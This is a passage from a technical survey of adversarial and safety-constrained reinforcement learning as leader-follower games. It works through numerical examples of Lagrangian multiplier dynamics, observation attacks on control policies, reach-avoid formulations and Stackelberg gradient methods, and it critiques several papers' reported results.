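Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated this as a control engineering problem. The ordinary update adds up past violations, as does the integral term of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the kind that keeps an oven at a set temperature. They added the proportional and derivative terms. The proportional term raises the multiplier in line with the current violation and drops as soon as the violation does. In the robot example, it pulls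 *p* back toward one half, so the cycles shrink. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is increasing, even before the cost reaches the limit.

This method is now a common starting point. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo et al., 2022) and *TCRL* (Xu, Yao et al., 2026) both build on it when they add an adversary.

### When one adversary is not enough

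A robust version of the constrained problem requires the cost limit to hold against every adversary ν that the designer allows:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;J(\pi,\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\nu}\;J_c(\pi,\nu)\le d.$$

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) study this problem in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* and point out that it contains two separate searches for an adversary, because the adversary that is worst for return need not be the worst for cost. For example, an adversary that makes a car stop in an empty lane greatly reduces its return without causing a crash, while one that nudges the car slightly during overtaking may cause a collision but barely affect its average speed.

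Training only one adversary and scoring it by the lost reward plus λ times the added cost can go wrong. Suppose the leader is fixed, its cost without an attack is 1, the cost limit is 2, and the adversary can choose between two attacks.

| Attack | Reward lost | Cost added | Total cost | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 13 |

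Attack B scores 1 + 3λ, so the adversary picks A whenever the multiplier λ is below 3. The program then measures a cost of 1, which is within the limit, and lowers λ. This makes B even less attractive, and λ falls to zero. The policy now looks safe, although B would raise its cost to 4. If λ starts above 3, the adversary picks B, the program measures a cost of 4, and λ rises. Training therefore detects the violation only if λ starts high enough. PID terms do not fix this, because the measured cost under A stays below the limit and there is no oscillation to damp.

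The problem may be worse while the leader is still learning. A high multiplier could push the leader toward a policy that B cannot harm. The adversary would then return to A, the multiplier would fall, and the leader could drift back to its old policy without anyone measuring the violation.

Training two adversaries avoids the problem. One minimises the return and picks A, while the other maximises the cost and picks B. The multiplier update uses the cost of 4 that the second adversary finds, so the multiplier rises from any starting value. However, the program has to train another adversary and simulate more episodes.

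In an ordinary constrained problem, if some policy stays strictly within the limit, the game has the same value whether the policy or the multiplier moves first. Ganguly and colleagues explain that the argument for this fails when the two searches have different answers. In the example, at λ = 3, two separate adversaries would lower the Lagrangian by 10 + 9 = 19, but a single adversary can lower it by only 10.

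### A fixed penalty

Ganguly and colleagues keep a single adversary but change its score. Written in terms of cost, their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\Big\{J(\pi,\nu)-\lambda\,\big[J_c(\pi,\nu)-d\big]_+\Big\},$$

with λ fixed at a high value. If the leader stays within the limit under every attack, the penalty is zero and the adversary simply minimises the return, which is what the original problem asks for. If some attack does break the limit, the penalty has to be large enough for the adversary to choose that attack. In the example, B exceeds the limit by 2 and scores 1 + 2λ, so the adversary picks it only if λ is above 4.5. A fixed λ cannot drift below this threshold, but the designer doesn't know the threshold in advance.

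Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm, RHC-UCRL, trains several neural networks to predict the next state and uses their disagreement to measure what it has yet to learn. It chooses the leader's policy using the most favourable dynamics that still fit the data, which encourages exploration, and the adversary's policy using the least favourable. Under smoothness assumptions, they prove that the average violation and the average gap to the best worst-case return both shrink to zero as training continues. The bound grows exponentially with episode length. It also covers violation only under the adversary the algorithm picked, which may not be the worst one for cost, so this guarantee also depends on a large penalty.

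The experiments are small. In one, the leader balances a pole on a cart while the adversary disturbs the speeds of both. With λ = 30, the leader's return approached 500 after about 4,000 episodes, and its cost stayed below the limit of 30. A version with no constraint exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000 onward. Ganguly and colleagues did not compare their method with one that trains separate adversaries for return and cost.

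Xu and colleagues' claim to be the first to study safety-constrained learning under explicit adversarial dynamics is too broad. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023), which they cite, already trains a policy to stay safe under the worst external disturbance. In 2022, Liu and colleagues had required a cost limit to hold against every adversary, although their adversaries falsify observations and do not change the dynamics. Xu and colleagues' guarantee on regret and constraint violation may still be new.

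### Attacks on what the policy sees

Liu and colleagues asked which sensor errors are most dangerous for a policy that has learned to respect a cost limit. Their max-cost attack uses a critic to find the false observation within distance ε of the true state that leads to the action with the highest predicted cost. Their max-reward attack does the same for predicted reward.

Raising the reward is a very effective way to make a policy unsafe. The best safe policy has the highest return of all policies within the safety limit, so if an attack raises its return further, its new behaviour must break the limit. This attack is also hard to notice by monitoring the return, which holds steady or improves.

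An older attack picks the false observation that changes the policy's behaviour most, much like the adversary in BARPO. It lowered returns, as attack A does in the example, but often failed to raise costs, probably because a robot that performs badly tends to avoid dangerous areas. In one task, it raised the cost less than random noise did.

Liu and colleagues trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots on two tasks. In one, the agents run between two boundaries under a speed limit. In the other, they earn reward for circling but must stay in a region smaller than the circle. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary constrained training first, then for training against the max-cost attack.

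| Task | Return without attack | Cost under max-cost attack | Cost under max-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 506 | 184 / 0.0 | 184 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 263 | 79 / 3.0 | 79 / 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 615 | 66 / 2.2 | 121 / 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 270 | 39 / 1.4 | 89 / 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 310 | 24 / 0.9 | 20 / 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 122 | 67 / 1.9 | 81 / 9.0 |

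The ordinary Car-Run policy had a cost of only 0.16 without an attack. Training with random noise gave almost no protection, since the max-cost attack still raised the policy's cost to 184. Training against the max-cost attack sharply reduced costs on every task, but it also reduced the return without an attack by 10 to 56 per cent.

In theory, a policy that stays within its cost limit under the attack that raises cost the most also stays within it under every other attack of the same size. The max-cost attack in the experiments only approximates that worst case, because it relies on a learned critic. On Car-Circle, the max-reward attack caused more than twice as much cost to the ordinary policy as the max-cost attack did, so the max-cost attack was not the worst available. The last column is also the fairer test, because the policies had not trained against the attack it reports.

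Training against the max-cost attack removes the trap in the two-attack example, because this adversary always picks B. But the program also measures the return under that attack, so the leader gets no training against A. Liu and colleagues accept this because they rank safety above return.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar choice for a car that turns left across oncoming traffic. The car earns reward for speed and loses reward for collisions. Its adversary earns reward only for collisions, so it has no incentive to use sensor errors just to slow the car down. The adversary also learns to plan a series of small errors that lead to a crash several steps later.

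The car's policy has two constraints, each with its own multiplier. One limits the collisions that the adversary's critic predicts for the car's actions on true observations. The other keeps the car's actions on false observations close to its actions on true ones. With the largest sensor errors, the car completed 87 per cent of its turns, compared with 68 per cent for DARRL, a 2024 method that also trains a constrained policy against a collision-seeking adversary. An ordinary constrained policy completed 5 per cent, although it completed every turn when there was no attack. With the smallest errors, DARRL was slightly ahead, at 97.4 per cent against 96.0. The headline improvement of 27.9 per cent is the relative gain over DARRL at the largest errors, where the absolute gap is 19 percentage points.

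### Errors that build up over time

In Liu and colleagues' attacks, the sensor error can jump from one extreme to the other between steps. A failing sensor is more likely to drift. The attacks in TCRL therefore limit how much the error $p_t$ can change from one step to the next:

$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|,\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

The permitted change grows over time, so an error can start small and build up.

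Xu and colleagues do not train the leader's cost limit against a learned attacker. Instead, they train a critic to estimate the worst-case cost directly:

$$Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}Q_c(s',a')\Big].$$

Here Ω(*s*′) is the set of all actions that the policy might take if it received any observation within ε of the true state *s*′. The critic estimates cost as if the policy always took the highest-cost action in this set, and the cost limit applies to this estimate. The estimate does not depend on how successive errors are linked, so it covers both linked and unlinked errors. To make rewards harder for an attacker to predict, two further constraints prevent strong correlation between successive rewards and abrupt changes in their distribution.

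The experiments used four tasks with ten random seeds each. Each cell in the table gives two costs, first for training against Liu and colleagues' max-cost attack and then for TCRL.

| Task | Cost under max-cost attack | Cost under linked attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 / 15.6 | 25.3 / 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 / 6.6 | 29.3 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 / 7.6 | 2.8 / 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.44 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.18 |

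On every task, TCRL had the lower cost under the linked attack but the higher cost under the max-cost attack. Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduces cost by up to 190.77 times, but this figure compares its cost of 0.18 on Car-Run with the 34.52 of a policy trained on random noise. The stronger rival's cost on that task was 0.36, twice that of TCRL. The worst-case critic does contribute, since removing it raised the cost on Ball-Run under the linked attack from 1.6 to 27.6.

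The linked attack is probably far from the worst case. It uses a single adversary that minimises predicted return minus λ times predicted cost, with λ below 1, so it has the same weakness as the single adversary in the two-attack example. Against a policy with no robust training on Car-Run, it raised cost to 31 and cut return from 814 to 684, while the max-cost attack raised cost to 282 and return to 882. The limit on how fast the error can change may explain part of this difference.

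The linked attack performed even worse against TCRL. On all four tasks, TCRL's return was higher with the attack than without it. On Car-Run, for example, it was 900 with the attack and 760 without. Xu and colleagues attribute this to TCRL's cautious behaviour in normal conditions. But an attacker trying to lower the return would have done better by not changing the observations, so TCRL's low costs in the last column are weak evidence of robustness.

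### Replacing expected cost with reach-avoid safety

All these methods limit an average. An expected cost of 2 could mean a cost of 2 in every episode, or no cost in 99 episodes and 200 in the hundredth. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to Lagrangian methods in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. In a reach-avoid game, the question is instead whether the system can reach a goal without ever entering a forbidden state.

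Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, a method that trains reach-avoid policies for robots, define the game with two margin functions. The target set contains the states *x* where ℓ(*x*) ≥ 0, and the failure set contains those where *g*(*x*) < 0. For a drone, ℓ might measure how far it is inside its landing zone, and *g* its distance from the nearest obstacle minus a safety gap. The score of a trajectory is

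$$\max_{\tau\ge 0}\;\min\Big\{\ell(x_\tau),\;\min_{0\le s\le\tau}g(x_s)\Big\}.$$

Suppose ℓ is −2, −1 and 1 at three successive steps, while *g* is 3, 1 and 2. The drone is in the landing zone at the third step, and its smallest safety margin so far is 1, so its score is 1. If *g* had been −0.5 at the second step, the score would have been −0.5, even though the drone finished safely. The total cost could still be low despite that failure.

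The controller chooses an action *u* to raise the score, and the disturbance chooses *w* to lower it. If *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is the next state, the value of the game satisfies the Isaacs equation

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max\big\{\ell(x),\;\max_{u}\min_{w}V(f(x,u,w))\big\}\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum lets the controller either take the current target margin or continue to the next state. The outer minimum caps the result at the current safety margin, so the value in a failure state is negative.

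At every step, the disturbance moves after seeing the controller's action, which is the cautious assumption. Suppose a car can pass a pedestrian on the left or the right. If the pedestrian can step into whichever side the car has chosen, both choices end in a collision and the value is negative. If the pedestrian had to move first, the car could take the other side.

If *V*(*x*) ≥ 0, the controller has a policy that takes the system from *x* to the target without entering the failure set, under any permitted disturbance. If *V*(*x*) is negative, the disturbance can prevent this. The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside the permitted range or what happens after the system reaches the target.

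This formulation needs no multiplier, and one adversary is enough because there is only one quantity to attack. However, the exact value is hard to compute. Wang and colleagues note that numerical methods with verifiable guarantees can handle only five or six state variables. Larger systems need neural networks, which may wrongly output a positive number for *V*(*x*).

A reach-avoid score also leaves out ordinary rewards such as speed or low energy use. Rao and colleagues add these back while requiring the system to avoid failure at all times, with no target set to reach. Their method trains one critic for safety and another for the combined objective. The safety critic's estimate caps the combined value, so reward above the cap doesn't count. The designer must multiply the safety margin by a large constant, or the cap would also discard reward that the system can earn safely.

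Rao and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated control tasks with an adversarial disturbance. Its highest average cost on any task was 0.03. Two Lagrangian methods were much less consistent, with average costs of 153 and 17 on their worst tasks. The new method did not always earn the most reward. On one walking task, a Lagrangian method had a return of 3,963 and a cost of 0.25, while the new method had a return of 2,870 and no cost. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their strict guarantee no longer holds once neural networks approximate the critics.

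### Learning from recorded data

Sometimes the leader can learn only from a fixed set of recordings, such as logs of human driving. The main danger is then that a policy looks good only because the data contain no examples of what it would do. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a Stackelberg game called WSAC. The policy is still the leader, but the followers are two critics instead of a physical disturbance.

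For each policy, many value functions fit the recorded data about equally well. Among these, the reward critic selects one that makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data, and the cost critic selects one that makes it look as dangerous as possible. A penalty for disagreeing with the data limits how pessimistic both critics can be. The policy then maximises its estimated advantage in reward, minus a penalty if its estimated cost is higher than the reference policy's.

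Using separate critics prevents the most pessimistic estimate of reward from masking the most pessimistic estimate of cost. The leader can also safely fall back on copying the policy that produced the data, because its estimated advantage is then zero in both reward and cost, whichever value functions the critics choose. It therefore has an incentive to deviate only where the data support an improvement.

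Wei and colleagues prove that WSAC can match or improve on the reference policy's return while keeping the same level of safety, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for *N* recorded samples. The proof assumes an idealised optimiser for the policy. Safety is also measured relative to the reference policy, so if that policy often crashes, the new one can crash just as often and still satisfy the guarantee.

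## Computing the leader's update

The leader seeks the policy with the highest return after the follower responds. Retraining the follower after every small change to the leader's policy would measure that return directly, but a training run makes thousands of such changes. Practical methods therefore estimate the follower's response or ignore it.

### A game with two numbers

A small zero-sum game is enough to compare the methods. The leader chooses a number θ, the follower chooses a number ψ, and the leader receives

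$$f(\theta,\psi)=\tfrac12\theta^2+2\theta\psi+\tfrac12\psi^2.$$

The leader maximises *f* and the follower minimises it. For a fixed θ, the slope of *f* in ψ is 2θ + ψ, so the follower's best response is ψ = −2θ. Substituting this response gives the leader −1.5θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so the origin is the Stackelberg equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because with ψ fixed at 0 the leader receives ½θ² and gains by moving θ away from 0 in either direction.

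### Gradient descent-ascent and the timescale ratio

The cheapest method repeats three steps:

1. Run some episodes with the two current policies.
2. Estimate each player's gradient while holding the other player's parameters fixed.
3. Move both players one step along their own gradients.

With equal learning rates, this approximates the simultaneous game. Each player treats the other as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct when the opponent's policy is fixed but wrong while both players are learning.

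In the example, the leader's gradient is θ + 2ψ. At θ = 1 and ψ = 0 it equals 1, so the leader moves away from the equilibrium. The gradient turns negative only after ψ has fallen below −θ/2, and the follower has to get there before θ has grown too far. Let τ be the timescale ratio, the follower's learning rate divided by the leader's. For very small steps, the two players follow the smooth paths

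$$\dot\theta=\theta+2\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=-\tau(2\theta+\psi).$$

The matrix of this system has trace 1 − τ and determinant 3τ. Its solutions converge to the origin when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive, so descent-ascent converges only if τ is above 1. At τ = 1 the players' parameters circle the origin indefinitely, and below 1 they spiral outward.

For a general payoff ½*a*θ² + *b*θψ + ½*c*ψ² with a Stackelberg equilibrium at the origin and *c* > 0, the same calculation gives a threshold of *a*/*c*. The ratio must therefore be higher when the follower's objective is flatter. With *a* = 1, for example, reducing *c* from 1 to 0.1 means the ratio must exceed 10. In a neural network, the curvature varies by direction and changes during training, so nobody knows the threshold in advance.

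Real training takes finite steps, which adds a second condition. If both players move at the same time and the leader's step size is η, each step multiplies the squared size of the oscillation by 1 − (τ − 1)η + 3τη². At τ = 2, the oscillation shrinks only if η is below 1/6. The limit rises to 1/4 at τ = 4 but drops to about 0.13 at τ = 20, because the follower's steps are then large enough to overshoot. A faster follower therefore helps only up to a point unless the leader also slows down.

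Descent-ascent can thus settle at an equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) prove more generally that, in zero-sum games where each player controls one number, any point that attracts descent-ascent is a Stackelberg equilibrium, provided the follower's objective curves there as it would at a local optimum. With more parameters, their proof needs extra conditions, although they had trouble finding counterexamples among randomly generated matrices.

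### A faster follower or more follower steps

Raising the follower's learning rate adds no computation per step. Jin and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, as the ratio of the follower's learning rate to the leader's grows without limit, the points to which gradient descent-ascent converges are local Stackelberg equilibria.

The other common option is to leave the learning rates unchanged and give the follower several steps for each leader step. Godbout and colleagues do this in ACREL. Their program updates the leader after one episode, then the adversary after each of the next *K* episodes, and repeats. This schedule requires more episodes because each follower step needs fresh data.

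Suppose θ = 1 and the follower takes three steps of size 0.5 from ψ = 0. It moves to −1, then −1.5, then −1.75, close to its best response of −2. The leader's gradient is then 1 + 2 × (−1.75) = −2.5, which points toward the equilibrium. The exact best response would give −3, the slope of the reduced objective −1.5θ² at θ = 1.

Because the game is zero-sum, the leader can compute the correct gradient here while treating the follower as fixed. At the follower's best response, *f* is flat in ψ, so a small shift in ψ leaves the leader's return unchanged to first order. This is usually false in a general-sum game. Suppose the leader still maximises *f*, but the follower now minimises ½(ψ + 2θ − 1)². The follower's best response is ψ = 1 − 2θ, and the leader's reduced objective is ½ − 1.5θ², which is again highest at θ = 0. But a leader that ignores how ψ changes with θ computes a gradient of 2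 − 3θ and stops at θ = 2/3, where it receives −1/6 instead of ½. More follower steps would not correct this, because the calculation already assumes that the follower plays its exact best response.

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020) accept this risk in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their game, the policy maximises its return inside a learned model of the environment, while the model minimises its prediction error on the data the policy collects. When the policy leads, the algorithm fits the model thoroughly, then takes one cautious policy step that ignores how the model will change. The game is general-sum, so the ignored term may be nonzero. Rajeswaran and colleagues justify dropping it by citing methods in other fields that work well without it.

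The order of updates matters even when each player takes only one step. If the follower moves first and the leader uses the follower's new parameters, the example at τ = 2 converges for leader step sizes up to about 0.54, compared with 1/6 when both players use the old parameters. Changing the order requires no extra computation, and two programs described as descent-ascent may use different orders.

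### Anticipating the follower's next steps

A leader can also account for the follower's learning rule. LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, assumes that the opponent is about to take one gradient step of size β. If *J* is the leader's return and *F* is the objective that the follower maximises, the leader's update direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J+\beta\,(\nabla^2_{\theta\psi}F)\,\nabla_\psi J.$$

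The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\theta\psi}F$ measures how a change in the leader's parameters changes the follower's gradient, and $\nabla_\psi J$ measures how a change in the follower's parameters affects the leader's objective. In the example, the leader's update direction is θ + 2ψ − 2β(2θ + ψ). At θ = 1, ψ = 0 and β = 0.5, it equals −1, so the leader moves in the right direction even before the follower responds. In continuous time, the update converges if τ exceeds 1 − 4β, so any positive τ works when β is at least 0.25.

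LOLA anticipates one step of the other player's learning, which usually falls short of a best response, so it lies between the simultaneous and the Stackelberg game. In the original method, both players can anticipate each other, in which case neither is a follower. Fiez and colleagues observe that this line of work gives a player something like a leader's advantage but still analyses Nash equilibria.

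The leader can look further ahead by differentiating through several follower steps. The program records the follower's *K* steps and computes how a small change in θ would change the final ψ. After the three steps of size 0.5 in the example, the leader gradient is −2.94, compared with −2.5 for the plain gradient, which ignores this change in ψ, and −3 for the exact answer. Each follower step of size 0.5 halves the error of the plain gradient and quarters that of the differentiated one, so three differentiated steps are as accurate as six ordinary ones. The differentiated gradient approaches the Stackelberg gradient as *K* grows, including in general-sum games, provided the follower's steps converge to a best response.

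### ERNIE

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, use this approach in a method called ERNIE, which trains teams of cooperating policies, such as the controllers of neighbouring traffic lights. As in BARPO, the adversary looks for the small observation error δ that changes a policy's output most. The policy's loss includes a penalty proportional to that change. Training repeats these steps:

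1. Start from an initial error δ and take *K* gradient steps that increase the change in the policy's output.
2. Compute the gradient of the penalty with δ held fixed.
3. Add a term for how δ would have changed with the policy's parameters.
4. Update the policy with the sum.

An earlier version of the method omitted the third step, and Bukharin and colleagues found its training quite unstable. The extra term adds little computation because it requires only the product of second derivatives with a vector, which takes two additional backward passes through the network. It helps that the follower here is a short vector rather than a second network with its own training history.

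Bukharin and colleagues compared versions with and without the third step on two altered traffic tasks, one with changed car speeds and one with noise added to the observations. They used ten random initialisations for each method. The best runs were about equally good for all methods. The full version did better overall on both tasks, and it beat ordinary training mainly by having fewer poor runs.

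They attribute the benefit to the leader's knowledge of how the adversary will react. But the policy is penalised for exactly the quantity that the adversary maximises, so this part of the game is zero-sum. If the adversary found the true worst error, the third step would add nothing. The extra term probably helps because the adversary stops after *K* steps.

### Deriving the Stackelberg gradient

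The full Stackelberg gradient replaces a fixed number of follower steps with a formula for how the best response itself moves. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, turn it into a training method. The derivation starts from the fact that at a best response ψ\*(θ) the follower's gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_\psi F(\theta,\psi^*(\theta))=0.$$

This holds for every θ near the current one, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to θ is also zero:

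$$\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}F+\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}F\,\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}=0.$$

Let $H=-\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}F$ be the follower's curvature, which is positive in every direction at a strict best response. Solving for the unknown derivative gives

$$\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}=H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}F.$$

The implicit function theorem guarantees that the function ψ\*(θ) exists and is smooth near the current point, as long as *H* has an inverse and *F* is smooth enough. The chain rule then gives the leader's total derivative:

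$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta J+(\nabla^2_{\theta\psi}F)\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\psi J.$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, and the second is a correction for the follower's response. In the example *F* is −*f*, so *H* is 1 and the mixed derivative is −2. The total derivative is θ + 2ψ − 2(2θ + ψ) = −3θ, which does not depend on ψ. The leader therefore moves toward the equilibrium from the first step, even if the follower has not moved, and the players do not circle. At τ = 2 the leader's step size can be as large as 2/3, four times the limit for descent-ascent.

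In a zero-sum game the correction vanishes once the follower reaches its best response, because $\nabla_\psi J$ is then zero. The correction therefore only compensates for a follower that has not yet reached its best response, and extra follower steps can do the same. In a general-sum game the correction usually remains even when the follower plays its best response. In the variant that stopped at θ = 2/3, the total derivative is again −3θ, and the leader reaches the correct solution.

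The table gives the leader's gradient in the original example at θ = 1, starting from ψ = 0, with follower steps of size 0.5. The exact gradient is −3.

| Update | Leader's gradient | Extra work per leader step | Game it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent-ascent, equal rates | 1 | None | Simultaneous |
| Descent-ascent, fast follower | 1, then near −3 once the follower catches up | None | Stackelberg, if zero-sum |
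| Three follower steps first | −2.5 | Three follower updates | Stackelberg, if zero-sum |
| LOLA | −1 | One product with mixed derivatives | Between the two |
| Differentiating through three steps | −2.94 | Three follower updates and a pass back through them | Stackelberg, approximately |
| Stackelberg gradient | −3 | A linear system in the follower's curvature | Stackelberg |

### The inverse Hessian

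$H^{-1}$ takes the most computation of any part of the formula. *H* is a Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each of the follower's parameters, so for a network with 5,000 parameters it has 25 million entries. The program also has to estimate these entries from sampled episodes, and inverting *H* magnifies the estimation errors wherever the true curvature is small.

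The example shows how much damage a bad estimate can do. With an estimate *h* in place of the true curvature of 1, the leader's update direction becomes

$$\Big(1-\frac4h\Big)\theta+\Big(2-\frac2h\Big)\psi.$$

If *h* is 0.1, the update direction is −39θ − 18ψ. At θ = 1 and ψ = 0 it points the right way but is 13 times too large, and at τ = 2 the leader's step size must be below about 0.05. If *h* is −0.5, the direction is 9θ + 6ψ, which pushes θ away from the equilibrium whenever ψ is near zero. Convergence in continuous time then requires a ratio above 9, so this leader does worse than one that uses no correction.

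When ψ = −2θ, the correction is zero, so both estimates give the correct −3θ. Keeping the follower close to its best response therefore also limits the harm from a poor curvature estimate, at least in zero-sum games.

#### Damping

The usual safeguard adds a positive number λ, the damping, to every diagonal entry of *H* before inverting it. (This λ has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier.) In the example the correction shrinks by a factor of 1 + λ, and the timescale ratio must exceed

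$$1-\frac{4}{1+\lambda}.$$

For λ up to 3, any positive ratio works. At λ = 9 the ratio must be above 0.6, and as λ grows this minimum approaches 1, the minimum for plain descent-ascent. For large λ the damped inverse is close to 1/λ times the identity matrix, which gives the LOLA update with β = 1/λ. Huang and colleagues likewise describe the leader's update first resembling LOLA and then becoming the ordinary policy gradient as damping increases.

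They add that damping ensures the estimated Hessian has an inverse, but this is true only if λ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature in the estimate. Adding 0.5 to an estimate of −0.5 gives zero, which has no inverse. Adding 0.6 gives 0.1, the other bad estimate in the example. A small increase in damping may therefore make training worse before further increases improve it.

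#### Approximations

The first of two common approximations avoids building the matrix *H*. The correction needs only the vector $H^{-1}\nabla_\psi J$, which the conjugate gradient method finds by repeatedly multiplying *H* by trial vectors. Ordinary backward passes can compute each product. However, the method relies on the curvature being positive in every direction.

The second approximation replaces *H* with a matrix that never has negative curvature. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter changes the follower's action probabilities. It does not measure the curvature of the follower's return, so the size of the correction may be wrong. But in the example, the required ratio stays below 1 for any positive estimate of the curvature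 and rises above 1 for any negative estimate. A wrong size is therefore usually less harmful than a wrong sign, if the leader's steps are small enough.

In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the leader designs a robot's body, limb by limb, and the follower learns to control it. On a stair-climbing task, their method reached a return of about 6,000 with the Fisher matrix and about 2,500 with the directly computed Hessian. Of the six damping values they tried, those from 0.5 to 10 all worked well, while zero damping and infinite damping, which removes the correction, did worse. Across all tasks, the method's returns averaged 20.66 per cent higher than those of the strongest competing method.

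These are the most detailed tests of the approximations, but the follower is a partner rather than an adversary. It maximises the part of the leader's return that it can influence, so the correction vanishes at its best response, as in a zero-sum game. The printed update also appears to have the wrong sign. For a follower that maximises its return, the matrix of second derivatives is negative near the optimum. Dai and colleagues replace it with the positive Fisher matrix but keep the minus sign, which reverses the correction. This may be only a misprint, but if the code follows the formula, the gains must come from something other than the leader anticipating the follower's response.

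### Stack-PG

Stack-PG is Huang and colleagues' version of the Stackelberg gradient for policies that learn from sampled episodes. They use it with the RRL-Stack objective, in which the adversary's reward combines harm to the leader with the return of an oracle policy. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the leader and the adversary, and another with the oracle and the adversary.
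2. Estimate the leader's ordinary gradient and the effect of the adversary's parameters on the leader's return.
3. Estimate the adversary's mixed derivatives and its curvature, using the oracle's episodes as well.
4. Add damping to the curvature, invert it, and compute the correction.
5. Update the leader with the ordinary gradient plus the correction, then update the adversary with its own gradient.
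6. Train the oracle in the new environment, usually for several steps.

Huang and colleagues compute the Hessian directly, which limits their method to small networks. They leave conjugate gradients and similar shortcuts to future work. MAGICS, the reach-avoid method for robots, also uses this kind of implicit correction.

One experiment isolated the effect of the update rule by fixing the game on the lander task at α = 0.5, where the adversary maximises regret, and training with three rules: descent-ascent with one adversary step per leader step, descent-ascent with three, and Stack-PG. Training was more stable with Stack-PG, and its results varied much less across the five seeds.

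This is a fair test of the correction, because the game is not zero-sum and extra adversary steps alone cannot supply the missing term, but it does not show why the correction helped. Three steps may leave the adversary far from its best response, in which case ten might have narrowed the gap. The correction also gives the leader the incentive, described earlier, to choose a worse policy against a regret-maximising adversary, and a smoother training curve does not rule this out.

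### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Huang and colleagues rely on the theorems in Fiez and colleagues' 2020 paper for Stack-PG's convergence. These theorems require twice continuously differentiable objectives and concern equilibria where the follower's objective and the leader's reduced objective each have strictly positive curvature in every direction if minimized, or strictly negative curvature if maximized.

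For zero-sum games with exact gradients and small enough steps, the Stackelberg update is stable at such an equilibrium and at no other point where both gradients vanish. Descent-ascent, by contrast, can settle at points that are neither kind of equilibrium. If the players start close enough to the equilibrium, the Stackelberg update shrinks their distance from it by at least a fixed factor per step. This bound can be loose. For the example at τ = 2, it guarantees a hundredfold reduction within 83 steps, but with step sizes of 0.4 for the leader and 0.8 for the follower, four steps are enough from θ = 1 and ψ = 0.

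The guarantee is weaker for general-sum games. An update that starts near a suitable equilibrium still converges to it under an additional condition on the derivatives, but the update may also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. In both kinds of game, it almost never converges to a saddle point.

With noisy gradients, players that start nearby still converge, but only in the limit of infinitely many steps. The noise must average to zero, and both learning rates must shrink over time, with the leader's shrinking faster so that the timescale ratio grows without limit. The 2019 version of the work adds a high-probability bound for a finite number of steps.

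The theorems do not cover a follower whose objective is linear in its own parameters. In the game *xy*, for example, the follower's curvature is zero everywhere, so $H^{-1}$ does not exist, even though the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues suggest adding a small curved term to the follower's objective in such cases. The same problem arises when the follower is the Lagrange multiplier in a constrained problem, because the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier. The Stackelberg gradient then exists only with damping or an added curved term.

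The theorems also don't establish whether training starts close enough to an equilibrium, or whether that equilibrium is a good one. They don't cover Stack-PG as Huang and colleagues ran it, because the theorems require a slower leader and plain gradient steps, while Huang and colleagues gave every player the same learning rate and used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. Inverting a sampled Hessian also gives a biased estimate of the inverse, even when the Hessian estimate is unbiased. For example, if a curvature estimate is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, its average is the correct 1, but the average of its inverse is 1.33. The leader then overcorrects by a third on average, and averaging more updates doesn't remove the error.

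## Training failures caused by the optimiser

Training can fail even when the game has a good solution and both players compute exact gradients. Linear-quadratic control is the clearest example. The next state is a linear function of the current state, the control and the disturbance, the cost is quadratic, and each policy is a small set of numbers called gains. This setting has no network or critic that could cause the failure, and theory gives the correct solution for comparison.

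### A control problem with one state

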